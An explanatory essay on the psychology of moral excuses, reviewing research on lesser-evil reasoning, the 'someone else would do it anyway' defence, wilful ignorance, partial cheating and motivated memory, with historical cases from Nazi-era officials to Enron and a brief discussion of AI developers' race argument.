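Lesser-evil reasoning requires someone to estimate harms that have not happened yet, when one answer would let him keep his job. Bandura described how people bend such estimates when they use advantageous comparison to justify violence. They first rule out peaceful options as ineffective, then judge that their violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Because the future is uncertain, almost any threat can look large enough to justify violence, even a small one that might grow.

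Bandura cites an experiment by Thomas Gilovich in which people decided how the United States should respond when a dictatorship threatened a small country. They favoured intervention more when the description of the crisis included details reminiscent of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, than when it included details reminiscent of Vietnam. The comparison people had in mind changed what they thought would happen if the United States refused to act.

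Liu and Ditto's *What Dilemma?* (2013) tested whether moral judgments affect factual ones, using versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several from a runaway trolley. The more participants thought the killing was wrong in itself, the less likely they thought it was to save anyone. The same pattern appeared for real issues such as capital punishment, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* notes it for stem cell research. People who thought a practice was immoral also tended to think it didn't work, so they didn't have to choose between their principles and good results.

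That could just mean that people oppose practices they believe to be useless. To check, Liu and Ditto had participants read essays on whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention its effects, but they still changed what readers believed about its costs and benefits. This is good evidence that moral views can shape factual beliefs, at least on a question where most people know little about the facts.

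According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the link was stronger among people with firm moral convictions who considered themselves well informed, which the researchers called "particularly disheartening". *What Is Right Is Right*, a later chapter by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, calls the process "factualization", in which people construct factual-looking justifications for moral views they already hold. People may see nothing wrong with this. In three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support.

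An official who has decided that staying is acceptable could do the same in the other direction, by coming to believe that his successor would be a monster and that his own memos do little harm. The experiments didn't test anyone in that position, and he would have more at stake than their participants did.

People also choose principles to fit the case. Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked participants whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save a hundred musicians. For some, the man was Tyrone Payton and the musicians belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For others, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while conservatives showed no reliable difference. In another study, conservatives were more accepting of military attacks that would kill civilians when the civilians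 were Iraqi than when they were American.

The participants did not seem to think that the victim's race should matter. When they judged both versions of the musicians' dilemma in turn, they tended to give the same answer to both. But each person could believe that he was applying a general principle about saving the greater number. Someone who accepts "sacrifice a few to save many" when his own ministry does it could check himself by asking whether he would accept it if the other side did it.

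Daniel Effron, Dale Miller and Benoît Monin (2012) studied the credit people give themselves for bad things they did not do. White participants had to identify the culprit in a crime, and the evidence pointed clearly to a white suspect. When the other suspects were Black, participants had passed up a chance to accuse an innocent Black person, and they felt they had better evidence of their own virtue. In further experiments, participants who had passed up such racist alternatives showed less sensitivity about race and made choices about jobs and money that favoured white people more.

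The researchers then made some white participants worry that they might be racist. These participants remembered more Black people in an earlier task than other participants did, and so remembered passing up more chances to be racist. The paper reports six experiments, and each of its two main findings appeared in three of them. But other researchers have had trouble replicating related experiments in which doing a good deed seems to make people feel freer to do a bad one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

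If people do invent worse alternatives, Lösener's memoir needs careful reading. He recalled that his team at Nuremberg sent Hitler four versions of the new law, from the harshest to the mildest, and Hitler chose the mildest. He called this a great success and took some credit for it. According to Luban, nobody has found the four drafts. They may have existed and been lost, but remembering harsher drafts would also have helped Lösener justify his part in the law.

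### One step at a time

People can go badly wrong by considering each choice separately, even if they compare the options accurately every time. Suppose Anna's ministry asks her to help with three measures, one after another. Each time, if she refuses, someone else will carry out the measure more brutally.

| Measure | Harm if Anna helps | Harm if she refuses at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the district's residents | 1 | 3 |
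| Cancelling their leases | 10 | 14 |
| Evicting them | 40 | 50 |

Helping is the lesser evil in every row. By the end, Anna has taken part in 51 units of harm. But suppose the ministry could not have made a good list without her. If she had refused at the start, it would have made a clumsy list (3 units) and evicted only the people it could find (20 units), for a total of 23.

She misjudged the list because she counted the harm it did but not what it made possible. Once the list exists, refusing to cancel the leases can't undo it, so the comparison again favours helping. It is also easier to judge a new measure against the last one than against the situation before any of them, so eviction seems like just the next stage to someone who has already cancelled the leases.

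Officials in the Netherlands were in a similar position. In 1937 the Dutch government had told them that if an enemy invaded, they should stay at work for the sake of the population, but leave if their work came to help the enemy more than it helped the Dutch. This is close to the test Anna should apply, and officials had to judge for themselves which side their work helped more.

In October 1940, five months after invading the Netherlands, the Germans required public servants to fill in a form declaring whether they were Jewish, and nearly all of them did. In November the Germans suspended the Jewish officials. Early in 1941 Dutch offices registered the country's Jews, and in July 1942 the deportations to Auschwitz began. About three quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, a far higher share than in France or Belgium. Historians usually give several reasons for the difference,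 including the kind of occupation, the difficulty of escape and the thorough registration.

Nobody filling in the form in October 1940 could have known about the gas chambers, which did not exist yet. An official could honestly have thought that refusing would cost him his job and help nobody. A limit he had set in advance, such as never sorting people by race, might still have led him to refuse, because he could have applied it without predicting what the Germans would do with the forms.

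## What changes when people think someone else would do it anyway?

The replacement excuse is "if I don't do it, someone else will." A Dutch official filling in the German form in October 1940 could tell himself that if he lost his job, somebody else would do it. Hans Prause defended the signatures on the deportation trains in much the same way. Unlike a lesser-evil argument, which usually assumes that the replacement would do more harm, this excuse only assumes that there would be a replacement.

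A person is pivotal if their choice decides whether the harm happens. People who say someone else would do it anyway are claiming not to be pivotal, and they are often right. Philosophers have argued about whether that makes the act all right, and economists have tested whether people behave worse when they believe they aren't pivotal.

### The scientist and the bandits

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist considering a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this is a good defence, it will cover nearly anything, because somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he thinks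 the excuse is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their results.

Glover separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from a weaker one, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but in the English text quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

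Glover concludes that when harm builds up gradually, each person causes a fraction of it. If a hundred acts like mine add up to one noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. This principle applies to his example of bandits who each steal one bean from every villager's bowl, and to people who leave their heaters on during a power shortage. It doesn't apply to an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. A scientist's decision to take a weapons job that someone else would otherwise fill is more like the vote, because the same weapons get made either way.

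Glover doesn't think it helps to answer the scientist with the common question "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that "that" has to include everything relevant about the act. Here, it means taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. If every scientist did that, the country would have the same weapons.

Glover finds the side effects of refusing a more promising reason to turn the job down. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research that his replacement might not have bothered to do. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he may find it hard to keep the lying out of the rest of his life. One refusal can also encourage another, which Glover calls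 a spiral. Spirals work in the other direction too, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped.

Side effects don't always give the scientist enough reason to refuse the job. Suppose he is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work. Glover accepts that the consequences may then favour taking the job. Many people would still want the scientist to refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle, but he doesn't think it makes their choices right, because other people may suffer when they refuse to take part.

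Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, describes a further worry, that if most people believed harmful acts were fine when they made no difference, they would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover's reply is consistent, though odd to publish. He says that a moral view can be correct even if it would be better to keep it quiet.

### Two people shoot at once

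The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither shooter harmed him, even though together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

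Parfit rejects the simpler solution of giving everyone an equal share of the result. Suppose four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth person is ready to take your place. On the equal-share view, joining the rescue earns you credit for 25 lives, which is more than the ten you could save by yourself elsewhere. But if you go elsewhere, the fifth person steps in and all 110 people live, so the fact that someone else will do it is an excellent reason to leave the miners to them.

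*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection to Parfit that if belonging to a harmful set matters, then merely taking part matters, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares. Jackson, another critic, denies that consequentialists are mistaken to judge an act by its own effects.

The case of the two shooters also differs from the scientist's. Both shooters fired, but the scientist's replacement hasn't done anything yet, so there is no set of harmful acts for the scientist to join. Parfit's principle therefore seems better suited to cases where several people act than to cases where one person acts and someone else would have been willing to.

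Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances of a large effect. Suppose an airline adds a flight for every 150 extra tickets it sells. One passenger's ticket probably changes nothing, but it has a 1 in 150 chance of adding a flight, so on average it adds one passenger's share of a flight. Someone who says the plane would have gone anyway is probably right, but he ignores the small chance that his ticket adds a flight.

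The last mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring effects that nobody can perceive, like the loss of a single bean. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that such effects matter when they reach large numbers of people, as they allegedly did after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

### A mouse or ten euros

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people do more harm when their choice is less likely to decide the outcome. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. In one group, 124 participants decided alone. Each could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. In this group, 46.0% took the money.

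The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of the group had chosen. Each person could take €10, but if even one person did, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every group's mice died.

The mice had been bred for other experiments but turned out to be unsuitable, and laboratories normally gas such surplus mice because keeping them costs money. The researchers kept alive the mice that participants saved. Their defence of the study is that the mice would have died without it, and this replacement argument is a good one because some lived as a result. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus, so this can't explain their choices.

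The rules account for most of the reason every group's mice died, because all eight members had to refuse for the mice to live. If people in groups had refused at the same 54% rate as people who decided alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been less than 1% (0.54^8), and nearly every group would still have killed its mice.

The excuse may explain the rise from 46.0% to 58.6%. The difference is moderate, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time. But people in groups risked killing eight mice instead of one, which should have made them more reluctant.

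### Why refusing looks like a bad buy

Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. Suppose Lena is in one of the groups and cares only about consequences. Let *c* be how much she minds the death of the eight mice, with the €10 counted as 1 unit. If *c* is 3, their death is as bad for her as losing €30. Let *p* be the chance that she is pivotal, meaning that all seven other people refuse.

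1. If Lena takes the money, she gains 1 and the mice certainly die, so her result is 1 − *c*.
2. If she refuses, she gains nothing and the mice still die unless all the others refuse too. On average her result is −(1 − *p*)*c*.
3. Taking the money is at least as good when 1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

If Lena refuses, she loses €10 for certain but saves the mice only with probability *p*. The smaller *p* is, the more she has to care about the mice for refusing to be worth €10.

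| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance that Lena is pivotal | She takes the money if *c* is at most | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| No others (she decides alone) | 100% | 1 | €10 |
| 80% | 21% | about 4.8 | about €48 |
| 41.4%, the rate in the experiment | 0.2% | about 480 | about €4,800 |

If the others choose to kill as often as participants did in the experiment, someone who cares only about consequences should take €10 to let eight mice die, even if she would pay €1,000 to save them. Her decision gives the others more reason to take the money too. In this way, a few people who would kill even when deciding alone can draw in others who would not, and then people who are even more reluctant.

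Many participants overestimated their chance of being pivotal. The true chance was about 0.2%, but half of them put it at about 10% or less and a quarter put it above 35%. As a result, the groups behaved better than the model predicts for people with accurate beliefs. Even among participants who were certain that they made no difference, 17.9% refused.

People who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money (a correlation of -0.54). This fits the model, but participants stated their beliefs right after choosing. Those who had just taken €10 had a reason to decide that it made no difference, and they may also have assumed that others would do the same.

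### Going first and going last

The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept it. This time, the difference is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

Another 87 people, who were not involved, estimated how likely a participant was to be pivotal. On average, their estimates were about the same as those of the participants, who had money at stake. If wanting the money had distorted the participants' beliefs much, the two sets of estimates should have differed.

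Groups then made the same choice again after learning whether anyone had cancelled their donation. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. The increase in the groups apparently came from people finding out that their restraint had been useless, rather than from making the choice a second time.

In another version, 240 people chose one after another and could see what those before them had done. About 32% took the €10 while the donation was intact, and about 95% did once somebody had cancelled it. Those who took the money after that are hard to blame, because the donation was already gone and taking it harmed nobody.

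The people who went first had no such defence. In the first round, 43.3% of them took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% took it. Most of those who had turned it down in the first round had seen someone after them cancel the donation, and they probably expected that to happen again. They may well have been right, but those who took the money made the cancellation certain.

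### A market in cancelled vaccines

In an earlier mouse experiment, Falk and Szech (2013) found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9% in a market. The market ran for ten rounds while the people deciding alone chose once, so the gap could have come from repetition and not, as many readers concluded, from markets corrupting people. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied trading and repetition separately, using donations for leprosy surgery in India, and found that repetition caused the decline in moral behavior and trading did not.

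Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024, *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*) thought these experimental markets left out an important feature of real ones, where a competitor can usually step in if someone holds back. In most of the experiments, each person could trade only once, so anyone who held back reduced the total number of trades.

Researchers set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Trades became less profitable as the market went on, until the buyer and seller had only €0.20 to divide between them. In one version each person could make one trade, and in another each could make three. In a third, unrestricted version, anyone could make all 15 of the market's trades, so a person who held back left the profit to somebody else.

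In the unrestricted market, 83% of traders tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 16% in the one-trade market and 32% in the three-trade market. Part of this gap comes from the rules, because by the time the last trade comes up in the one-trade market, four of the five buyers and four of the five sellers have already used their only turn. The volume of trade is a fairer comparison. The restricted markets reached 75.5% and 78.3% of what completely selfish people would have traded, and the unrestricted market reached 99%.

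Many people were willing to trade, although a few ruthless traders could have produced that 99% by themselves. Before trading, everyone had said how much money they would want for cancelling a donation. Even among the half who wanted the most, 72% tried to make the least profitable trades in the unrestricted market. When the researchers formed groups only of people whose answers were close to the middle, those groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

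The best evidence that beliefs about what other traders will do matter comes from two further sets of markets, both unrestricted. Just before one of the later trades, the researchers told people in the first set about an earlier session in which many traders had been active at that point, and people in the second about a session in which hardly anyone had. The first group expected about seven of the other nine traders to be active, and the second expected between three and four. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offers, 70% tried to trade in the first group and 44% in the second.

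Because the researchers decided who got which information, greed can't have produced the difference in beliefs. But hearing that lots of people had traded may also have made trading seem more acceptable, which is different from believing that somebody else would do it anyway. The researchers asked some traders directly how likely it was that a trade depended on them. The answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to be active, and didn't predict trading in the way the theory requires. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the question was too difficult. That is plausible, but traders' beliefs about whether a trade depends on them are still less well tested than their beliefs about what others will do.

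The traders did not seem to think that being replaceable made the trade all right. On average they rated cancelling a €1.50 donation in exchange for €1 as "somewhat socially inappropriate" at best, and their ratings were about the same after all three kinds of market. They were paid for matching the most common answer in their session, so the ratings show what they thought others disapproved of, which may differ from their private views. The excuse may therefore work without changing how people judge the act. People can think a trade is a bit shabby and also think it would be pointless to be the only one who refuses.

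An earlier version of the paper, *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), adds that people who had traded in multi-unit markets underestimated their fellow traders' morals. They had watched the others cancel donations for a few cents, and apparently didn't consider that the others might be doing it for the same reason they were. A belief that everyone else will do it can become self-fulfilling in this way. If every official in a ministry expects his colleagues to sign, they will all sign.

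### Does disapproval help?

Other experiments suggest that people don't always use the excuse. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, the economists Bartling and Özdemir reported that people did not use it when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. When no such norm existed, people were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could take the opportunity instead. In the version published under the same title in 2023, Bartling and Özdemir say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

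This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine market, where people ignored an existing norm. Perhaps "somewhat inappropriate" was too mild a norm to stop anyone, or norms weaken when people can watch others break them for profit. Nobody has yet run the experiment needed to decide between these explanations, which would have to vary both the strength of the norm and the chance of replacement in the same market.

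In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the effect of giving people this excuse. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to make three choices, each between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that took the same time. Some people first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't.

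In the preliminary results, reading this excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. A similar statement raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for that effect is weaker (p < 0.10). It had no clear effect on whether people chose apples from New Zealand or Germany. The group that read the excuse happened to include more supporters of the AfD, a far-right party that opposes climate policy (26%, against 20% in the group that read nothing). The researchers adjusted for this, but the effects are small enough for such differences to matter.

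A third group read nearly the opposite, that their seat might stay empty if they didn't take the flight. This raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, more than the replacement excuse did. A seat can't both go to someone else and stay empty, yet people accepted either as a reason to fly, which suggests that many of them were not thinking hard about what would happen to the seat.

No one in this study actually flew. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the participants and carried out one choice from each, paying €25 to those who had picked the flight and funding an emissions reduction for those who had picked the train. No other passenger could take a participant's place in that decision, so the excuse that someone else would do it anyway was irrelevant to the real stakes. It still influenced some people's choices.

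### Would someone else really have done it?

In October 2016, members of the British parliament proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that its forces were using British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that those countries would have fewer scruples. Falk and colleagues quote this as an example of the replacement excuse. They call it a refined version because the claim about scruples also makes it a lesser-evil argument.

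Johnson predicted that other countries would be quick as well as willing to replace Britain as a supplier. The Saudi air force flew British-supplied Typhoon and Tornado jets, which depended on British parts and technicians. Another country could have sold it different aircraft, but training pilots and setting up maintenance would have taken years, and the war was already under way. Sometimes one supplier's refusal makes a difference. Germany, which helps build the Typhoon, blocked a British sale of 48 of them to Saudi Arabia for several years and dropped its objection only in January 2024.

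Some AI developers make a similar argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. The constitution that Anthropic published that month for its Claude models describes the company's work as a bet that, if the technology is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the front. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt the work everywhere, reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, however careful the company that built it. Other critics say that careful companies cite the race as their reason for joining, but each one that joins speeds it up. The developers'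 argument works only if they have a large effect on how safely AI is built but very little on how soon. That is possible, but a company influential enough to change how safely AI is built would probably also change how soon it arrives.

Andrew Fastow was the chief financial officer of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding enormous losses. He played a central part in hiding them and later went to prison. He told an interviewer that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." He compared that excuse to saying murder is all right because someone else would have committed it.

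Fastow gave a more honest answer than Prause, but he may have conceded too much. He ran some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide its losses and made more than $30 million from them. A new finance chief might have been less ingenious, or might have asked awkward questions in the first week. Enron would also have had to explain to its auditors and investors why Fastow had left.

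## How do people protect their good opinion of themselves?

Fastow's former bosses at Enron, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, told a jury in 2006 that they had not known about his crimes. The judge instructed the jurors that they could treat deliberately ignoring a fraud as knowing about it, and they convicted both men.

People who do wrong can keep a good opinion of themselves by not finding out whether their actions hurt anyone. They may also cheat only a little, remember behaving better than they did, or treat a good deed as making up for a bad one. Psychologists and economists have tested all of these, and some of the most famous experiments have not held up.

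### Six dollars or five

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants choose between two payments, each of which also decided what an anonymous stranger received. The game had two versions:

| Choice | Participant gets | Stranger gets in version 1 | Stranger gets in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In version 1, the participant can give up one dollar so that the stranger gets four more. In version 2, option A is better for both of them. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of participants who knew they were playing version 1 chose the fair option, B.

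Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. Of them, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those who didn't click took the $6.

Taking the $6 without looking is not unfair in itself, because the stranger gets $3 on average from either choice. If these participants did something wrong, they did it by choosing not to click and look. A participant who means to act on what she learns has an even chance of giving up $1, so clicking costs her 50 cents on average and gains the stranger $2 on average.

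Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Their experiment was small, with 19 people in the first group and 32 in the second, but later researchers have repeated it many times. In *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) had chosen without looking. The share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies.

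*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is the first meta-analysis of wilful ignorance and covers 6,531 participants. According to the British Psychological Society, eight of the 22 articles it used were unpublished, which makes it less likely that the analysis included only studies that found an effect. Vu reports in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that 55% of people chose the generous option when they knew the consequences. When people could choose whether to learn the consequences, 40% chose not to, and the share of generous choices fell to 39%.

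### An excuse, or one click too many?

These people may have wanted an excuse to be selfish, or they may have been bored, hurried or confused. Vu and colleagues tested this by comparing the people who clicked with people who were told without having to click. If laziness or distraction were the only reasons for not clicking, the two groups should have been about equally generous. The people who clicked were 7 percentage points more generous, which suggests that some of the less generous people had avoided looking.

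That evidence is indirect, because conscientious people might both read instructions carefully and share money, even if nobody is avoiding information. Dana and colleagues' experiment found no such gap. Of those who looked and found themselves in version 1, 75% were fair, against 74% of those who were told, though this comparison involved very few people.

The 7 points also allow a rough estimate of what the people who didn't look would have done if someone had told them. If 55% of everybody is generous when told, and the 60% who choose to look are generous 62% of the time, then about 45% of the others would have given up the dollar if the facts had been on the screen. This assumes that clicking doesn't itself make people kinder. The estimate suggests that selfish people weren't the only ones who stayed ignorant.

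Zachary Grossman tested the effort explanation in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014) by changing what happened if people did nothing. When they had to click to find out, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click one button to find out or another to stay ignorant, 25% chose to stay ignorant. When they would see the information unless they clicked to avoid it, only 3% avoided it.

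In the middle condition, knowing and not knowing took the same effort, so laziness can't easily explain the 25%. The fall from 45% to 25% is harder to interpret. Some people probably didn't bother to click, but when people have to press a button to stay ignorant, ignorance may also be a weaker excuse, even to themselves.

Grossman and Hua cite other evidence that people want the excuse. Participants usually do click once ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, and in some experiments they stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated the original result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the researchers.

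But Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, and small changes to the experiment affect the results more than we would expect if everyone were carefully protecting a self-image. In one study, moving the two decisions onto separate screens greatly reduced ignorance, but in another it made almost no difference. Studies in Norway found no effect. An experiment on whether eating meat makes people avoid information about its harms had mixed results. A few people avoid finding out what generosity would cost them, so that they won't be tempted to keep the money.

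Both explanations are probably right about some people. Outside the laboratory, the starting point usually resembles Grossman's first condition. A clerk who schedules trains doesn't receive a report on what happens at their destination unless he asks. Someone who would have refused the work if he had been given the report may never ask for it.

### Cheating a little

People who do know the facts can still judge themselves leniently. Someone who would never take two pounds from the petty cash may take home an office pen worth the same amount. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued that people cheat for profit, but only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. They called this theory "self-concept maintenance". If the theory is right, reminding people of their moral standards just before they have a chance to cheat should reduce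 cheating.

In their best-known experiment, 229 people searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. The researchers promised to pay two randomly chosen participants $10 for each grid they solved. Before the task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and others listed ten books they had read at school. After the task, half of the participants tore out the page of grids and kept it, so nobody could check the score they reported.

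Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated this experiment in 25 laboratories with the original researchers' help. Their main analysis included 4,674 people from the 19 laboratories that met preset criteria or had an approved exception.

| Group | Grids solved, 2008 | Grids solved, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Books, could cheat | 4.22 | 3.35 |
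| Books, could not cheat | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Commandments, could cheat | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Commandments, could not cheat | 3.12 | 3.20 |

In 2008, people who had recalled books claimed more than one extra grid when they could cheat, while people who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed none. In 2018, the reminder made no difference. People who had recalled the Commandments reported slightly more grids than those who had recalled books, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. The results were much the same in every laboratory, and more religious samples didn't respond differently.

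However, there was hardly any cheating for the Commandments to prevent. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat reported solving only about 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, which may be due to chance. Students may now know about research on dishonesty, which Medical Xpress (2018) reports as one possible reason the results differed from the original study's. Verschuere told the site that the theory was "very appealing" but needed more replication. The experiment gives no reason to think that reciting the Commandments reduces cheating, but it is a weaker test of the theory that people cheat only a little.

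### What people do with a die

Economists have better evidence on this, from die-rolling games like the one in the experiments on delegating to machines. People roll in private and report the result, so researchers can't tell who lied, but they can compare all the reports with what a fair die would produce.

To find out whether people cheat a little, researchers need to see which numbers they report, because a few people cheating a lot can raise the average just as much. Verschuere and colleagues mention a die-roll experiment in which the average report was 3.63, slightly above the 3.5 expected from honest people, as an example of people cheating by small amounts. The average would be almost the same if one person in twenty always claimed a six and everybody else told the truth.

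In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had participants roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a five earned the most money, a four earned a little less, and a six earned nothing. About 35% of participants reported a five and 27% a four, though each number would come up about 17% of the time if everyone were honest. The extra fours are hard to explain unless some people lied but didn't choose the most profitable lie. The researchers estimated that 39% of participants were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as they could.

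*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. As Mazar and colleagues said, most people cheat less than they could get away with.

People who tell partial lies may be trying to look honest to others rather than to protect their opinion of themselves. A participant might report a four instead of a five because a five could make the researcher suspicious. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, separated the two motives by varying whether the researcher could later check the true number. More people told partial lies when the researcher could not check. A person knows he is lying in both cases, so the check should make little difference if he only wants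 to satisfy his own conscience. The result makes sense if he wants to look honest, because a modest lie only convinces someone who doesn't know the truth.

A different experiment gives better evidence that people convince themselves. James Konow (2000), as Spiekermann describes, had people stuff envelopes in pairs. Both did the same amount of work, but one earned more per envelope for no good reason and then divided their joint earnings. On average, the dividers kept 59%. They then divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain themselves, and still tended to favour the one with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally.

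Someone who only wanted the money had no reason to favour the better-paid stranger. Of the participants whose choices fitted the theory well enough to analyse, 39% showed this bias, apparently because they had come to believe in the rule that suited them. Spiekermann notes that they may instead have sided with the stranger most like them, a weaker form of the same partiality.

### Retractions in research on dishonesty

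In 2012, Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in. In 2020, the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate this. The next year, the scientists behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the original experiments, on the mileage drivers reported to an insurance company. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had supplied the data, denied fabricating them.

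Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, was another of the five. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence that someone had tampered with data in four papers she had co-written, including data from a different experiment in the paper about signatures. Harvard concluded that she had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies committing misconduct. Journals have retracted all four papers.

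These cases did not concern the Ten Commandments experiment, but they are a reason to be wary of striking results about dishonesty that nobody outside the original team has repeated. One such result comes from *Memories of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated over Time* (2016), in which Maryam Kouchaki and Gino reported that people remember their own unethical acts less clearly than their other acts. They called this unethical amnesia. The paper was not one of the four, but Stanley and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate the part about imagined cheating and found no such effect. It seems wiser to rely on other evidence about memory.

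### Remembering a bigger gift

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, studied memories whose accuracy they could check. Participants divided money five times, each time with a different anonymous person. After a few minutes of arithmetic, the researchers unexpectedly asked them how much they had given on average, and paid them more if they remembered correctly. In four of the five experiments, participants also said what they thought a fair share would be.

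Participants who had given less than they thought fair tended to remember giving more than they had, while those who had met their own standard remembered accurately on average, even if that standard was low. Someone who thinks 10% is fair and gives 10% can remember the amount correctly and still think well of himself.

Innocent guessing doesn't seem to explain why stingy people overestimate what they gave. People who can't remember might guess that they did what they usually think is fair, which would be too high for someone who was stingy. But then people who gave more than they thought fair should have guessed too low, and their mistakes went in both directions about equally often.

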